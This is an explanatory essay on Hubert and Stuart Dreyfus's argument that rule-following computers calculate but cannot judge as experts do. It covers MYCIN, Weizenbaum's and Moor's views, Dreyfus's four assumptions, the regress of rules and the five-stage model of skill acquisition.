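# Can computers judge, or only calculate? Hubert Dreyfus's critique and its reception

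## What does it mean to say that computers calculate but do not judge?

Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) was an American philosopher and one of the earliest critics of artificial intelligence. He argued that a computer following rules can calculate, and can even reach competent decisions, but cannot match the judgement of an experienced person. He developed much of the argument with his younger brother Stuart, a specialist in operations research (the mathematics of planning and allocating resources). Their claim is about what computers can do, whereas the view that computers may decide but should not judge is closer to a 1976 book by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. The difference matters because showing that computers cannot judge takes quite different evidence from showing that they should not.

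### A diagnosis, a threshold and a patient

MYCIN was a medical program of the 1970s that advised physicians on antibiotics for hospital patients with bacterial infections. *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (Moor, 1979) describes a consultation. The physician entered laboratory results and answered the program's questions. MYCIN then worked through more than 200 rules, each pairing a set of conditions with a conclusion or an action, and named the organisms probably responsible. After a few more questions about allergies, kidney and liver function, and the site of the infection, it recommended a treatment. It also displayed its reasoning on request. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable.

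*From Socrates to Expert Systems*, a draft by Dreyfus and Dreyfus from about 1997, points out that the program also estimated how reliable its own diagnosis was. Producing that estimate is calculation. Suppose a hospital then adds a rule to treat for any organism whose estimate passes a fixed threshold. Comparing the estimate with the threshold determines whether the patient is treated for that organism, so it is fair to call the result a decision, even though the rule adds only one more comparison to the calculation.

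A physician at the bedside may still wonder whether the estimate fits this patient. Perhaps a nurse mislabelled the sample, or the patient has a rare condition that the specialists who supplied the rules had hardly ever seen. Without being given a list of things to check, the physician notices something, sees that it matters in this case, and gives the estimate less weight. A programmer can add a rule for mislabelled samples once somebody has thought of them. Dreyfus built his case against rules on the question of whether such additions ever end.

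### The basic terms

Calculation here means reaching a result by applying explicit rules to separately specified facts, which includes much more than arithmetic. Bernard Williams, who reviewed Dreyfus's first book for The New York Review of Books, observed that for most interesting tasks a program cannot check every possibility, so it has to search "heuristically", following strategies that look promising. He added that such programs are as determinate as any others, since the program and the machine's earlier states still fix what the machine does next. A chess program is therefore still calculating even when its moves surprise its author.

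Judgement means assessing a particular case, including what matters in it, without a rule that settles the answer. A physician can exercise judgement in this sense even if her brain follows rules she is unaware of, as it may well do, because she has no rule she could consult to settle the case. People need judgement most in unstructured problems, where the relevant facts, options and goals are not clear in advance. Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, gives the example of a shopper who has locked the car keys inside the car. The goal could be to recover the keys or simply to get home, and a length of wire lying in the street becomes a relevant fact only once the shopper thinks of breaking in.

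"Deciding" is the most ambiguous of these words. Moor distinguished a narrow sense, which is just arriving at a course of action, from a broad sense, which includes investigating and weighing the options first. Drawing a card from a pack is a decision only in the narrow sense. Moor thought computers decide in the broad sense too, though sceptics might grant them only the narrow one. His example was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with a formula, and adjusted the formula's weights as it gained experience. If deciding means investigating options and choosing one based on the results, the program decided. This reasoning seems sound, and it is compatible with Dreyfus's argument.

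Symbolic AI, Dreyfus's original target, represents knowledge as explicit symbols and manipulates them by rules. MYCIN was an expert system, a program that applies rules obtained from human experts to one narrow field. It was also a decision-support system, because it gave advice and left the decision to the physician. A statistical prediction rule is usually much simpler. It is a fixed formula that combines measured factors into a forecast, as when a bank turns income and payment history into a credit score.

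Neural networks fit the definition of calculation less well. Their behaviour comes from numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts using examples, rather than from hand-written rules. Every step is arithmetic, but the network may contain no rule that mentions a symptom or a drug. A language model is a large neural network trained on text to predict and produce language. When people use one to grade or compare answers, it is called a model judge or, more usually, an "LLM-as-a-judge". It is often given a rubric, which is a list of criteria, sometimes with points attached.

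### The Dreyfus brothers

In the early 1960s, Hubert Dreyfus was an assistant professor at MIT, teaching philosophical theories of knowledge and perception. According to Brey, his students told him that the computer had made those theories obsolete, and that Marvin Minsky's laboratory at MIT was about to build a machine that could know and perceive for itself. Dreyfus discussed this with his brother Stuart, then a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation. Through Stuart, he got a commission from RAND to assess the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence. He concluded that they had shown computers solving certain specific kinds of problem but had learned nothing about intelligence as such. RAND released the report despite Newell and Simon's objections.

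At Harvard, where he arrived in 1947, Dreyfus had acquired a lasting passion for the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, according to the University of California Academic Senate's *Hubert Dreyfus*, an obituary by his colleague Hans Sluga. Heidegger belonged to phenomenology, a tradition that starts from the world as people experience it. Above all, Dreyfus took from him the idea that knowing-how comes before knowing-that. On this view, skill that shows only in performance is more basic than knowledge that can be stated as facts and rules. A person can ride a bicycle for decades without being able to say how. Dreyfus went on to teach at Berkeley for almost half a century, and Stuart became a professor of industrial engineering and operations research there.

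Their main texts on computers follow, with most of the dates from Brey and from Boom's *Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a publisher's author page:

- 1965: "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", Hubert's report for RAND.
- 1972: *What Computers Can't Do*, Hubert's book-length critique, which he revised in 1979.
- 1986: *Mind over Machine*, by both brothers, on human expertise and the programs meant to reproduce it.
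- 1988: "Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain", in which Dreyfus and Dreyfus contrast symbolic AI with attempts to imitate the brain.
- 1992: *What Computers Still Can't Do*, a further revision of the 1972 book.

### Who drew the distinction?

The contrast between calculating and judging is older than Dreyfus or Weizenbaum. *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972) traces the ambition to replace judgement with calculation back to Socrates, who demanded from Euthyphro a standard for telling pious acts from impious ones. Hobbes later said that reasoning is nothing but reckoning, and Leibniz hoped to end all controversies by calculation. Dreyfus wrote that, for the project to succeed, "all appeal to intuition and judgment must be eliminated", and the digital computer seemed at last to make that possible. An epigraph from Pascal at the front of the book contrasts the mathematical mind with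 the perceptive one, which judges rightly without being able to lay out its principles in order.

Dreyfus had contrasted calculation with judgement in print four years before Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, whose subtitle is *From Judgment to Calculation*. Weizenbaum, who taught at MIT and had written ELIZA, an early conversation program, had other sources too. Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, shows that he quoted the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who had complained in 1972 that policy-makers "did not judge; they calculated". Her complaint was about people, so in this sense humans calculate too.

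The distinction between deciding and choosing does come from Weizenbaum. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short summary of the book, describes deciding as a computational activity that can ultimately be programmed, and choice as the product of judgement. Judgement can take account of emotions and other things that have no number, and it can compare apples with oranges without first converting both to a common scale. In the hospital example, applying the threshold is deciding. Settling whether to go on treating a patient who is tired of treatment is choosing, because the physician and the patient have to weigh goods that nobody has put on one scale.

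"Decide but not judge" is a fair summary of Weizenbaum's position, though he used the words more loosely. Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024) quotes a passage in which Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial decisions and even "psychiatric judgments", but insists that they "ought not be given such tasks". Elsewhere in his book, Weizenbaum writes that "judgment" is not the proper word for a result determined by logic alone, a remark that Berry takes to be about computers. The two passages use "judgment" differently, but Weizenbaum's objection to giving computers these tasks does not depend on which usage one prefers.

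Dreyfus is not known to have used the formula. It does not appear in *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, where it would have suited the subject well. He published almost 200 papers, so he may have used it somewhere, but it was not how he normally put the matter. In a letter answering Williams, the slogan he claimed for himself was "computers can't be clever", which is about ability. He also conceded in the letter that AI's failures so far do not prove intelligent machines impossible, but he thought they left the optimists with the burden of showing how a program could either do without the human context or contain it.

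The Dreyfus brothers' own contrast is between two ways of being rational. They use "calculative rationality" for the rule-based reasoning of novices, advanced beginners and competent performers, the first three of their five stages of skill acquisition. A competent driver who comes off a motorway too fast considers the speed and the road surface and then decides whether to brake. An expert usually sees what to do and does it. In the brothers' terms, deciding is what people do before they become experts, so saying that computers can decide does not credit them with expertise.

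When they have time, experts reflect on their intuitions to test and improve them, not to replace them. The brothers call this deliberative rationality. Expertise can also involve calculation. Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) quote a passage from *Mind over Machine* in which a chess master works through sequences of moves and then evaluates the resulting positions intuitively, putting "calculation in the service of intuition". A physician does something similar when checking a drug dose against a table and then asking whether the patient looks well enough to take it. The dispute is over whether calculation alone could produce such judgments.

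### Three claims that are easy to run together

One claim about the nature of judgement is that rules cannot capture it. If this is true, no list of rules can reproduce what an expert knows, however long the list or fast the machine. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus explain that an expert has stopped following rules and responds instead to thousands of distinguishable situations. On their account, an expert who is asked for the rules can only recall those learned as a beginner.

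Dreyfus and Dreyfus make a separate claim that rule-based systems are "at best competent", meaning that they outperform beginners but never rival the experts whose rules they follow. This claim is about results, so a system's record can refute it, though such records need careful reading. Moor cites Samuel's checkers program as having beaten a champion. The Dreyfus brothers report Samuel's own account that the champion later won six games against it by mail.

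A claim about results can also be false while the claim about rules is true. A program might outperform experts by a method unrelated to theirs, and Moor thought that any machine that exceeded human competence would very likely do so on a different basis. Conversely, programs might get no further than competence merely because nobody had yet found the right rules.

In some fields, a decision-maker's record is hard to establish. A bet on a horse either wins or loses, and Moor calls this deciding under clear standards, where a good record makes reasons nearly superfluous. A professor's grades fall under fuzzy standards, where the record is unclear, so Moor would look at the justifications offered for particular grades. On the Dreyfus account, that test favours the machine, because experts cannot state what guides them and a rule-based program always can. The brothers describe a ballistics expert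 who has seen thousands of bullets and is certain of a match. A jury would disregard him unless he argued from individual marks and principles, and he has no special skill at doing that. But if the brothers are wrong, accepting that "the expert just sees it" protects bad experts from scrutiny. Neither side can settle this by definition, and the dispute makes the claim about competence much harder to test in a courtroom than in a game of checkers.

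The last claim is that machines ought not to judge even if they can. Moor distinguishes the ability to make decisions from the power to make them, and evidence of ability does not by itself confer power. Many people may be able to make a president's decisions, but only one has the authority. The Dreyfus brothers warned that over-reliance on calculative rationality would cause expertise to die out, and they wanted schools to cultivate intuition. But their warning rests on the premise that calculation is the inferior instrument. In his obituary of Hubert Dreyfus, Sluga notes that ethics and political philosophy lay outside Hubert's range.

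Weizenbaum's prohibition does not depend on Dreyfus's claim that rule-based programs stop at competence. If such a program's sentences in criminal cases satisfied every experienced judge who reviewed them for years, Dreyfus would have to give up that claim. Weizenbaum could keep his position, because he had already allowed that a computer might sometimes reach "correct" decisions, and objected to the basis on which it reached them.

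## Why did Dreyfus think judgement could not be reduced to rules?

Dreyfus started from the record of programs written between 1957 and 1967 to play games, solve problems, translate languages and recognise patterns. In all four areas the programs did well on easy cases and then stopped improving. Dreyfus thought they had run into difficulties that people never face, because people can take in a situation without checking facts against rules. He did not think the lack of progress was just the normal slowness of a young science. In most of his argument, he tries to describe how people take in a situation and to show that adding more rules would not give programs the same ability.

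### What people could do and programs could not

Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, named three human abilities he could not find in any program, and he kept all three in the 1972 book. One was fringe consciousness, people's marginal awareness of things they are not attending to, such as a ticking clock they notice only when it stops. His main example was chess. In a transcript that Simon had quoted, a player thinking aloud first notices that an opposing rook has no defender, then works through the moves that might exploit this. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the working through "counting out". The player mentions no search for the rook. On Dreyfus's account, cues from all over the board stay at the edge of the player's awareness and make one part of it look promising or dangerous. By contrast, MacHack, a chess program that Richard Greenblatt wrote at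 MIT, once spent fifteen minutes on a difficult position and considered 26,000 alternatives, where a human player considers 100 or perhaps 200.

Newell and Simon supposed that people went through such searches without being aware of them. Dreyfus asked why the player, if his unconscious search was fast and accurate, would switch to slow conscious counting once he had spotted the rook. If the unconscious search was poor, Dreyfus saw no advantage in a conscious version of it. He admitted that this was not a proof and claimed only that it put the burden of proof on the other side. Even that claim seems too strong, since an unconscious process might be good at spotting undefended pieces and bad at following long sequences of moves.

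Another ability was telling the essential from the inessential. The General Problem Solver, a program by Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw, worked by reducing the difference between the current state of a problem and the goal. To help it plan, its programmers sorted the twelve operations it could use on one set of logic problems. They classed eight as essential, because these changed an expression a great deal, and four as inessential. The program could then solve a simplified problem first and use the solution as a guide to the full one. Dreyfus pointed out that the programmers had decided for themselves what mattered in the problem before the program ran, leaving it only to search.

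Dreyfus called the remaining ability "ambiguity tolerance". "Stay near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow astronaut exploring the moon, who might be a mile away and still near. The listener makes the phrase as precise as the occasion requires and no more. Programs had no such flexibility. STUDENT, which Daniel Bobrow wrote to solve algebra problems stated in English, always treated "times" as a sign of multiplication. Given the phrase "the number of times I went to the movies", it would multiply "number of" by "I went to the movies".

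Dreyfus thought that recognising a face or an artistic style took all these abilities at once. He also described patients with brain injuries who could identify a triangle only by counting its sides and recalling that triangles have three. They recognised things by checklist, much as a computer did, and could not manage everyday life.

### The four assumptions

In 1965 Dreyfus blamed researchers' continued confidence, despite their stalled programs, on a single "associationist assumption", that all thinking consists of discrete, determinate operations. By 1972 he had divided it into four assumptions, which is an improvement because different evidence bears on each.

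The biological assumption is that the brain processes information in discrete steps, with neurons acting as on/off switches. Dreyfus treated this as an empirical claim that had already failed. A neuron either fires or doesn't, but John von Neumann, one of the inventors of the modern computer, had suggested in 1956 that the timing and density of the pulses carry the message. If so, the brain works at least partly with continuous quantities. Dreyfus added that even a digital brain might be a huge network of randomly connected neurons, with nothing resembling the rules in Simon's programs.

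According to the psychological assumption, the mind operates on bits of information by following formal rules. Newell and Simon had tested this by comparing their program's steps with the spoken reasoning of a person solving the same logic problem, and reported five mismatches. In one, the person went back and corrected an earlier step, which the program could not do. Dreyfus complained that they filled such gaps by assuming unconscious steps and then cited the programs as evidence for the psychological assumption.

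He also thought that people who made the assumption confused behaviour that rules can describe with behaviour that comes from following rules. Planets move as certain equations predict, but they do not solve the equations. Dreyfus imagined writing instructions for picking a red square out of a set of coloured shapes. One could say "count the sides", and perhaps explain how to identify a side, but it is hard to explain how to tell red from blue. At some point there are no further instructions to give, and the person simply sees the square.

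The epistemological assumption, that all knowledge can be put into formal rules, matters more because, as Brey points out, symbolic AI could succeed on this assumption alone. A program would not have to think as people do, so long as its rules produced the same behaviour. Dreyfus's reply draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that the things we group under one word may have no feature in common, only overlapping similarities like those between members of a family. However long a list of family features is, one can invent a new member whose features are similar to those on the list but match none of them exactly, and people might still see the likeness. Purposes can also change which features count. Pens used to have points, but when manufacturers put a ball at the end instead, people still called the thing a pen, presumably because they cared that its marks could not be rubbed out. Somebody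 who knew what pens were for would have had to revise an older rule for recognising them.

The ontological assumption is that the world consists of facts that are independent of one another and of any situation. Brey notes that the psychological and epistemological assumptions often rest on it, since context-free rules could hardly capture a world that was not made up of context-free facts. Dreyfus's best example against it is the word "danger" in chess. Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead, who is attacking and whether a forced mate is possible. But to define some of these, a programmer would have to say whether other pieces are in danger, so the definitions are circular. A human player avoids this by making "danger" only as precise as needed to choose the next move.

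He also described an experiment by the Soviet film-maker Pudovkin, who showed an audience the same shot of an actor's blank face after shots of a bowl of soup, a dead woman and a child at play. The audience saw the actor as thoughtful, then sorrowful, then happy. Context decided what they saw, but it also misled them, since the face never changed, and Dreyfus did not dwell on that.

### The commonsense background

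A defender of symbolic AI could accept most of these examples and conclude that programs needed more facts. Minsky estimated that great intelligence would take about a million of them, but he admitted that the programs of the time worked best when given exactly the facts they needed, and bogged down as their files grew. Dreyfus thought this admission was fatal, because every added fact gives a program more to search through to find the relevant ones. People seem to get better at finding the relevant facts as they learn more, so he inferred that their knowledge is not a store of separate facts.

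People rely on what is usually called the commonsense background, a general familiarity with things like pens, crowds and cinemas, most of which nobody ever states. Dreyfus's account of it draws on three philosophers, including Heidegger and the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. From Heidegger he took the view that people encounter things as already connected and meaningful, rather than first registering bare facts and then interpreting them. From Merleau-Ponty he took the idea that people can do this because they have bodies, which cope with their surroundings without analysing them. Anthony Oettinger, the Harvard computer scientist who wrote the preface to the 1972 book, found it curious that, on this account, the trouble with computers was the lack of a body more than the lack of a mind.

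Wittgenstein connected this to judgement. If a teacher points at a table and says "brown", a child who has no language yet cannot know whether the word refers to the colour, the shape or the table itself. The child has to share enough of the teacher's activities and interests to understand which one is meant. Wittgenstein thought people learned to judge in a similar way, through tips from someone more experienced. Unlike the rules for calculating, he wrote, the rules for judging do not form a system, and "only experienced people can apply them right".

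All three philosophers described human life as people experience it, often convincingly, but their descriptions cannot show what processes produce that experience. A person may see a room as meaningful at a glance because her brain has done a great deal of work on meaningless signals. Dreyfus needs a further argument to show that rules could never do that work.

### The regress of rules

The further argument is an old one. Aristotle had remarked that no formula tells us how far a man may go wrong before he deserves blame, because such questions depend on the particular case and we have to perceive the answer. Put as a series of steps, the reasoning goes like this:

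1. A rule has no effect until someone applies it to a case.
2. Applying it correctly takes a sense of the situation: whether the rule suits this case, and whether anything unusual about the case matters.
3. If having that sense consists in following a further rule, someone has to apply the further rule as well.
4. By step 2, applying the further rule takes a sense of the situation too, and so on without end.
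5. People do apply rules, and they do not take for ever about it.
6. So at some point they must size up the situation without following a rule.

In 1965 Dreyfus used a version of this argument against the goal of getting the General Problem Solver to work on improving its own operation, a goal that Minsky said Simon's group had set itself. For the computer to discover which facts and operations mattered for a type of problem, and write its own plan for solving it, its planning program would have to tell essential operations from inessential ones. Unless a programmer specified which were which, that program would need a higher planning program, which would have the same need. Dreyfus thought people escaped this regress because they did not start with fully specified goals. They often begin with a vague sense that something is unsatisfactory, and find out what they wanted when some action relieves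 it.

Dreyfus's example of betting on a horse illustrates the regress. A bettor can usually go by the horse's age, its jockey and its past performance. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just fought with the owner, and occasionally a fact like that decides the race. Suppose a program has a rule to back the horse with the best record, and a programmer adds an exception for jockeys who have fought with the owner. But this pair may fight every week and still win. The programmer can add a rule for telling serious fights from trivial ones, but whether a fight is serious depends on what it was about, how the two usually behave and how much the jockey wants the prize. Applying each new rule therefore takes the same knowledge of people that the first rule lacked.

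Dreyfus himself used the race to make a point about the number of facts rather than the layers of rules. If a machine checked whether it could ignore each possibly relevant fact, it would never finish in time to bet. If it left some facts out, it would sometimes miss what an intelligent person would catch. Sampling the omitted facts at random would not help, because the machine would need a complete list of them, and nobody can write one outside games like chess. Dreyfus said people manage because all these possibilities stay on the fringes of consciousness.

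This dilemma is weaker than it looks. Human bettors miss the goldenrod too, and a machine could make more money over a season than a shrewd bettor even if it lost some races the bettor would win. Dreyfus granted that a machine using only the standard facts might beat the average handicapper. A machine can also ignore a fact without examining it, if its designers can arrange for most facts never to come up. Dreyfus could reasonably ask how they would do that, but "the fringes of consciousness" only names the human solution and does not explain how it works.

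### Where calculation is enough

Dreyfus expected rules to succeed in some kinds of intelligent activity. His 1965 report sorts these activities into four areas by how well he thought rules would work in each. The table below begins with the two areas he considered fully programmable.

| Area | What it involves | His examples | What programs can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associationistic | Meaning and context do not matter; people learn by repetition | Memory games, mazes solved by trial and error, word-by-word translation | Search a list or follow a decision tree |
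| Simple formal | Meanings are explicit and independent of context; people learn by rule | Noughts and crosses, checkers, reading a typed page | Calculate the answer, or search far enough to play well |
| Complex formal | The same in principle, but too large to work through | Chess, Go, difficult proofs | Search selectively, with limited success |
| Non-formal | Meaning and context matter and nobody has made them explicit; people learn from examples | Riddles, translating natural language, recognising distorted patterns | Nothing |

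Dreyfus thought researchers treated intelligence as a single scale, and so mistook success at checkers for a first step towards understanding English. We may learn nothing about how people understand a sentence from a program that proves theorems, because a theorem's terms are already defined.

The boundary Dreyfus drew around complex formal activities has held up worst, since computers now beat the best human players at chess and Go. The damage to his theory is limited, because he had conceded that a machine could in principle work out every line of play in a finite game with fixed rules, and that the obstacle was only practical. He underestimated how far selective search and faster machines would go. The horse race is different because no fixed rules determine which facts are relevant to it.

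The map has another weakness, which shows in Dreyfus's treatment of programs that imitated investment bankers. He said they proved only that this part of banking was simple and stereotyped enough to formalise, and that the real intelligence had gone into finding the rules. If he could say the same of every success, no program could be evidence against his view. To his credit, he made some of his claims testable by naming translation and riddles in advance and offering the non-formal activities as milestones for testing machines.

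### Does a program have to interpret its rules?

The regress starts from the idea that someone has to apply a rule, which seems false of computers. When the contact in a thermostat closes, the boiler comes on without anything having to judge whether the room is cold enough for the heating rule to apply. A computer executes its instructions in the same way, so the regress ends at the hardware. Dreyfus knew this. In the introduction to the 1972 book he wrote that once someone had programmed the machine "there was no need for interpretation", and he later explained that psychologists liked computers because the machines followed rules without a little man inside to apply them.

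The objection also limits what the argument proves about people. According to step 6, people must at some point size up a situation without following a rule. Their neurons could still be carrying out some procedure that nobody has to understand or apply. If so, a computer could in principle carry out the same procedure.

The best answer open to Dreyfus is that the machine avoids interpretation only because someone has already done it. The betting program can execute "if the jockey has fought with the owner, disregard the record" without judgement. But somebody had to decide that shouting in the stable yard counted as a fight, and that the program needed an entry for fights. The General Problem Solver's programmers did this kind of work when they sorted its twelve operations. This seems right as a criticism of the programs Dreyfus was looking at, and it applies to any system that receives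 its facts in a form people have prepared.

The regress argument does not cover a machine that starts from raw sound and images and works out that there has been a fight by executing instructions at every step. To rule out such a machine, Dreyfus would have to say that no set of rules defined over these context-free elements could identify fights wherever people recognise them. He may have been right, but the regress does not establish it. The claim rests on the ontological objection and the poor record of the programs, which is why Seymour Papert of MIT, in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, could accuse him of mistaking his own inability to imagine an algorithm for evidence that none existed.

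Dreyfus accepted that some machine might be able to judge. He wrote in 1972 that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours, with sense organs and a body, would be intelligent. In 1965 he had allowed that a digital computer could in principle simulate the physical processes in the brain, but he dismissed the idea as impractical because nobody knew the equations and solving even the simplest would take far too long. He had good reason, though, to reject the hope of getting judgement from explicit rules applied to facts that people had separated from their context.

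Dreyfus sometimes claimed more than that. In his 1965 report, he wrote that machines able to handle the non-formal activities "could not be digital computers". This does not follow from his argument, because a digital computer can run a neural network, whose weights need not contain any rule about pens or jockeys. Dreyfus knew of such networks in 1972 but declined to discuss the work on them, saying it had produced no interesting results.

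## How do experts judge, according to the Dreyfus brothers?

If the regress argument works, people must at some point judge a situation without following a rule, which raises the question of how they learn to do so. The Dreyfus brothers' answer grew out of work on pilots. In an interview with Shields, Dorn and colleagues (1996), *Becoming Skilled in Doing What's Appropriate*, Hubert recalled that Jack Thorpe, an Air Force psychologist, disliked how pilots prepared for emergencies. They memorised rules and took a test on them every few months. Thorpe wanted them to practise in simulated emergencies instead, and he offered Hubert money to study the matter. Hubert refused because he knew nothing about pilots, but Stuart persuaded him. The brothers thought about car drivers and changed the cars to planes before handing over their work.

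At the time, Hubert assumed that learners start with concrete examples and gradually abstract more sophisticated rules from them. Stuart, who according to his brother had never read a philosophy book, asked himself what had happened when he learned to drive and to play chess. He concluded that learners instead move from general rules to particular cases. The brothers first set this out in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1980), a report the Air Force paid for, and then in *Mind over Machine*.

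### From novice to expert

The table follows a later summary by Stuart, *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus, 2004).

| Stage | What the learner notices | Where the plan comes from | Emotional involvement | How the learner acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Features that need no experience to recognise | There is none | Detached | Works it out from rules |
| Advanced beginner | Also aspects learned from examples | There is none | Detached | Works it out from rules and maxims |
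| Competent | Both, but attends only to what the plan makes important | The learner chooses it | Detached when deciding, involved in the outcome | Decides by reasoning |
| Proficient | Both, with the important ones standing out | It comes to mind unchosen | Involved in understanding, detached when deciding | Decides by reasoning |
| Expert | The same, with finer distinctions | It comes to mind unchosen | Involved throughout | Sees what to do and does it |

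A novice driver might learn to change into second gear when the speedometer reaches ten miles an hour. Anybody who can read a dial can follow this rule. A novice chess player learns what each piece is worth and to make any exchange that wins more than it loses. Neither rule works for long, because the car stalls on a hill or with a heavy load, and a good opponent will give up a valuable piece to get a better position.

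An advanced beginner has driven enough to recognise the sound of a straining engine, and changes gear by the sound as well as the speed. The instructor can name the sound, but the learner has to hear examples of it, because no list of features captures it. Chess players likewise learn from examples what a weakened king's side looks like, and can then follow the advice to attack one. The brothers call such advice a maxim, meaning that it helps only someone who already has some feel for the activity. Calculative rationality is therefore not quite the same as calculation, because by the second stage learners are already applying their rules to facts they had to recognise without a rule. A program given the maxim about gears would still need some way to tell when the engine was straining.

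As learners recognise more, they no longer know what to attend to, and performing becomes exhausting. They reach competence by choosing a plan, which lets them ignore some of what they see. A driver coming off the motorway thinks about speed and forgets about gears. A strong amateur chess player who has decided to attack the enemy king stops worrying about weaknesses in her own position. She can't rely on a rule for when to choose this plan, because there are more kinds of position than anybody could list. Novices can blame the rule when things go wrong, but the competent player chose the plan herself, so she feels elated if it works and sick if it fails.

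The brothers thought these feelings were necessary for getting any further. Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe a driver in a hurry who overtakes so dangerously that only another driver's quick reaction prevents an accident. If he responds by adopting a stricter rule about overtaking, they say, he will remain merely competent. If he lets the fright sink in without analysing it, he will probably be less inclined to overtake in similar situations, and over time he will learn to tell situations apart without relying on rules. The claim that a driver learns less by working out what he did wrong is surprising, and the example does not show that it is true.

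A proficient driver approaching a bend in the rain feels that the car is going too fast, without first considering the speed and the camber of the road. But he still has to decide whether to brake or just ease off the accelerator. A chess master likewise sees at once that she should attack, and then has to calculate how. The brothers' explanation is that there are far fewer ways of seeing a situation than of reacting to it, so the reactions take longer to learn. With more experience, experts have learned to distinguish between situations that call for the same plan but different actions, and an expert driver's foot comes off the accelerator without any decision. The brothers write in one text that a strong chess player can distinguish 50,000 types of position and in another that the number is 100,000, but they do not say who made either estimate.

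Stuart set out a neater version of the scheme in *Formal Models vs. Human Situational Understanding* (Dreyfus, 1981). He listed four mental capacities, each with a primitive and a sophisticated form. One capacity changes from primitive to sophisticated at each step up, so the four changes produce five stages. The number of stages therefore comes from how Stuart divided up a skill, and nobody had observed learners making exactly four jumps. The model now has a sixth stage, "mastery", for highly motivated performers.

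### How experts check their intuitions

Calculative rationality includes improving rules as well as applying them, as when a driver adopts a stricter rule about overtaking. Experts fall back on it in unfamiliar situations, where Hubert agreed that they could only think the problem through step by step. When a situation is familiar enough for experts to have an intuition, they use deliberative rationality to check that intuition if the matter is important enough and there is time.

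An expert who deliberates in this way asks whether the situation really is as it appears, rather than looking for the rules behind the intuition. The brothers thought that looking for rules would return the expert to the level of the competent performer. The expert questions how the situation appears because a person can reach a mistaken view of it by a series of reasonable steps. Each event is interpreted in light of the one before, so after several events the person may see the situation quite differently than if they had begun from another sensible starting point. The brothers call getting stuck in such a view "tunnel vision".

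Hubert's best example was an Israeli fighter pilot whom he and Stuart had interviewed. The pilot had just shot down a very good opponent and assumed that the next one was equally skilled. Nothing he tried worked, the other man's moves kept surprising him, and he was in serious trouble. Then he realised that his opponent was a complete beginner who was doing everything wrong, and he shot him down immediately.

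The pilot was lucky to realise this in time. Stuart described a more methodical way for a business manager to avoid the same mistake. The manager deliberately attends to matters he has been dismissing as unimportant, and asks experts he trusts what they would do and what they think matters. If the situation still looks the same, he can be more confident. If he can now see it quite differently, he looks for more information until only one view remains convincing. When there is no time for that, he acts on the view that seems slightly stronger, or chooses something that would be tolerable whichever view is right.

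This is sensible advice, and it answers the complaint that the brothers simply tell experts to trust their instincts. But it will not help much if the manager's colleagues have all had the same experience and overlook the same things, in which case a calculation might be a better check than another opinion. Stuart allowed that an expert might check an intuitive decision by consciously examining particular features, though he gave this a minor role.

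### Why experts recite beginners' rules

Edward Feigenbaum, a leading builder of expert systems, thought that experts still followed rules but were no longer aware of them, just as adults are no longer aware of the rules they follow to tie their shoes. He saw the programmer's job as recovering these rules. But when he suggested a rule to an expert, the expert would often agree, then add that anyone who had seen enough patients or rocks would know it was not really true. Feigenbaum complained that the knowledge was in danger of turning into "ten thousand special cases".

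The Dreyfus brothers thought that this was what expertise consisted of, and that it explained why expert systems were at best competent. A computer given only the rules that an expert remembers from being a beginner can apply them faster and more accurately than any beginner, and to many more facts, but it lacks everything the expert has learned since.

Hubert supported this with two stories, though he named no study for either. In the first, Air Force instructors taught new pilots to scan their instruments in a fixed order and believed that they did so themselves. Psychologists tracked the instructors' eye movements and found that their scanning order varied with the situation. In the second, beginners, competent people and experts watched videos of paramedics giving CPR and had to say which were experts. Only the expert viewers could identify the expert paramedics. The competent viewers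 picked competent paramedics, who were following the same rules as they did.

If the story about the pilots is accurate, it shows that experts can be sincerely wrong about how they do their job, which is a serious problem for anyone building a program by interviewing them. But the instructors may still have followed a more complicated rule that they could not report. Stuart admitted in 1981 that no argument of principle ruled out unconscious rules, and said only that there was no experimental evidence for them.

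The brothers' conclusion about programs therefore applies less widely than they suggested. It covers only programs whose rules come from asking experts, and even there it may be too strong. When Feigenbaum's expert says that a rule fails once you have seen enough patients, he is telling the programmer something no beginner knows, and the programmer could ask which patients it fails for. A programmer could also watch what experts do and look for rules that fit, or ignore the experts and rely on the machine's speed. Stuart knew in 1981 that chess programs already played quite well by brute force, but he argued that chess was a special case because a list of facts describes a chess position completely.

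### The evidence from chess

Stuart presented the stages mainly as descriptions for readers to compare with their own experience, and asked them to agree only if the descriptions seemed right. This is a reasonable way to begin with driving and chess, where practice clearly makes people better. It is much less secure for business managers, whose success may just be luck. Stuart took it as an axiom that experience improves managers' decisions, and acknowledged that his conclusions would be unjustified if it did not.

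Stuart also had some experimental evidence, part of which came from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason studied in the 1960s. Four cards show A, D, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. The answer is A and 7, but most people choose A and 4, or only A. In a later experiment, 24 people imagined that they were sorting post and had to check that every sealed letter carried a fivepenny stamp. Twenty-two chose the right envelopes, but only seven solved an abstract version of the problem. Stuart thought that experience had taught them the right response directly, with no reasoning in between. But he could see that others would say they had grasped the logic unconsciously, and the scores fit either explanation.

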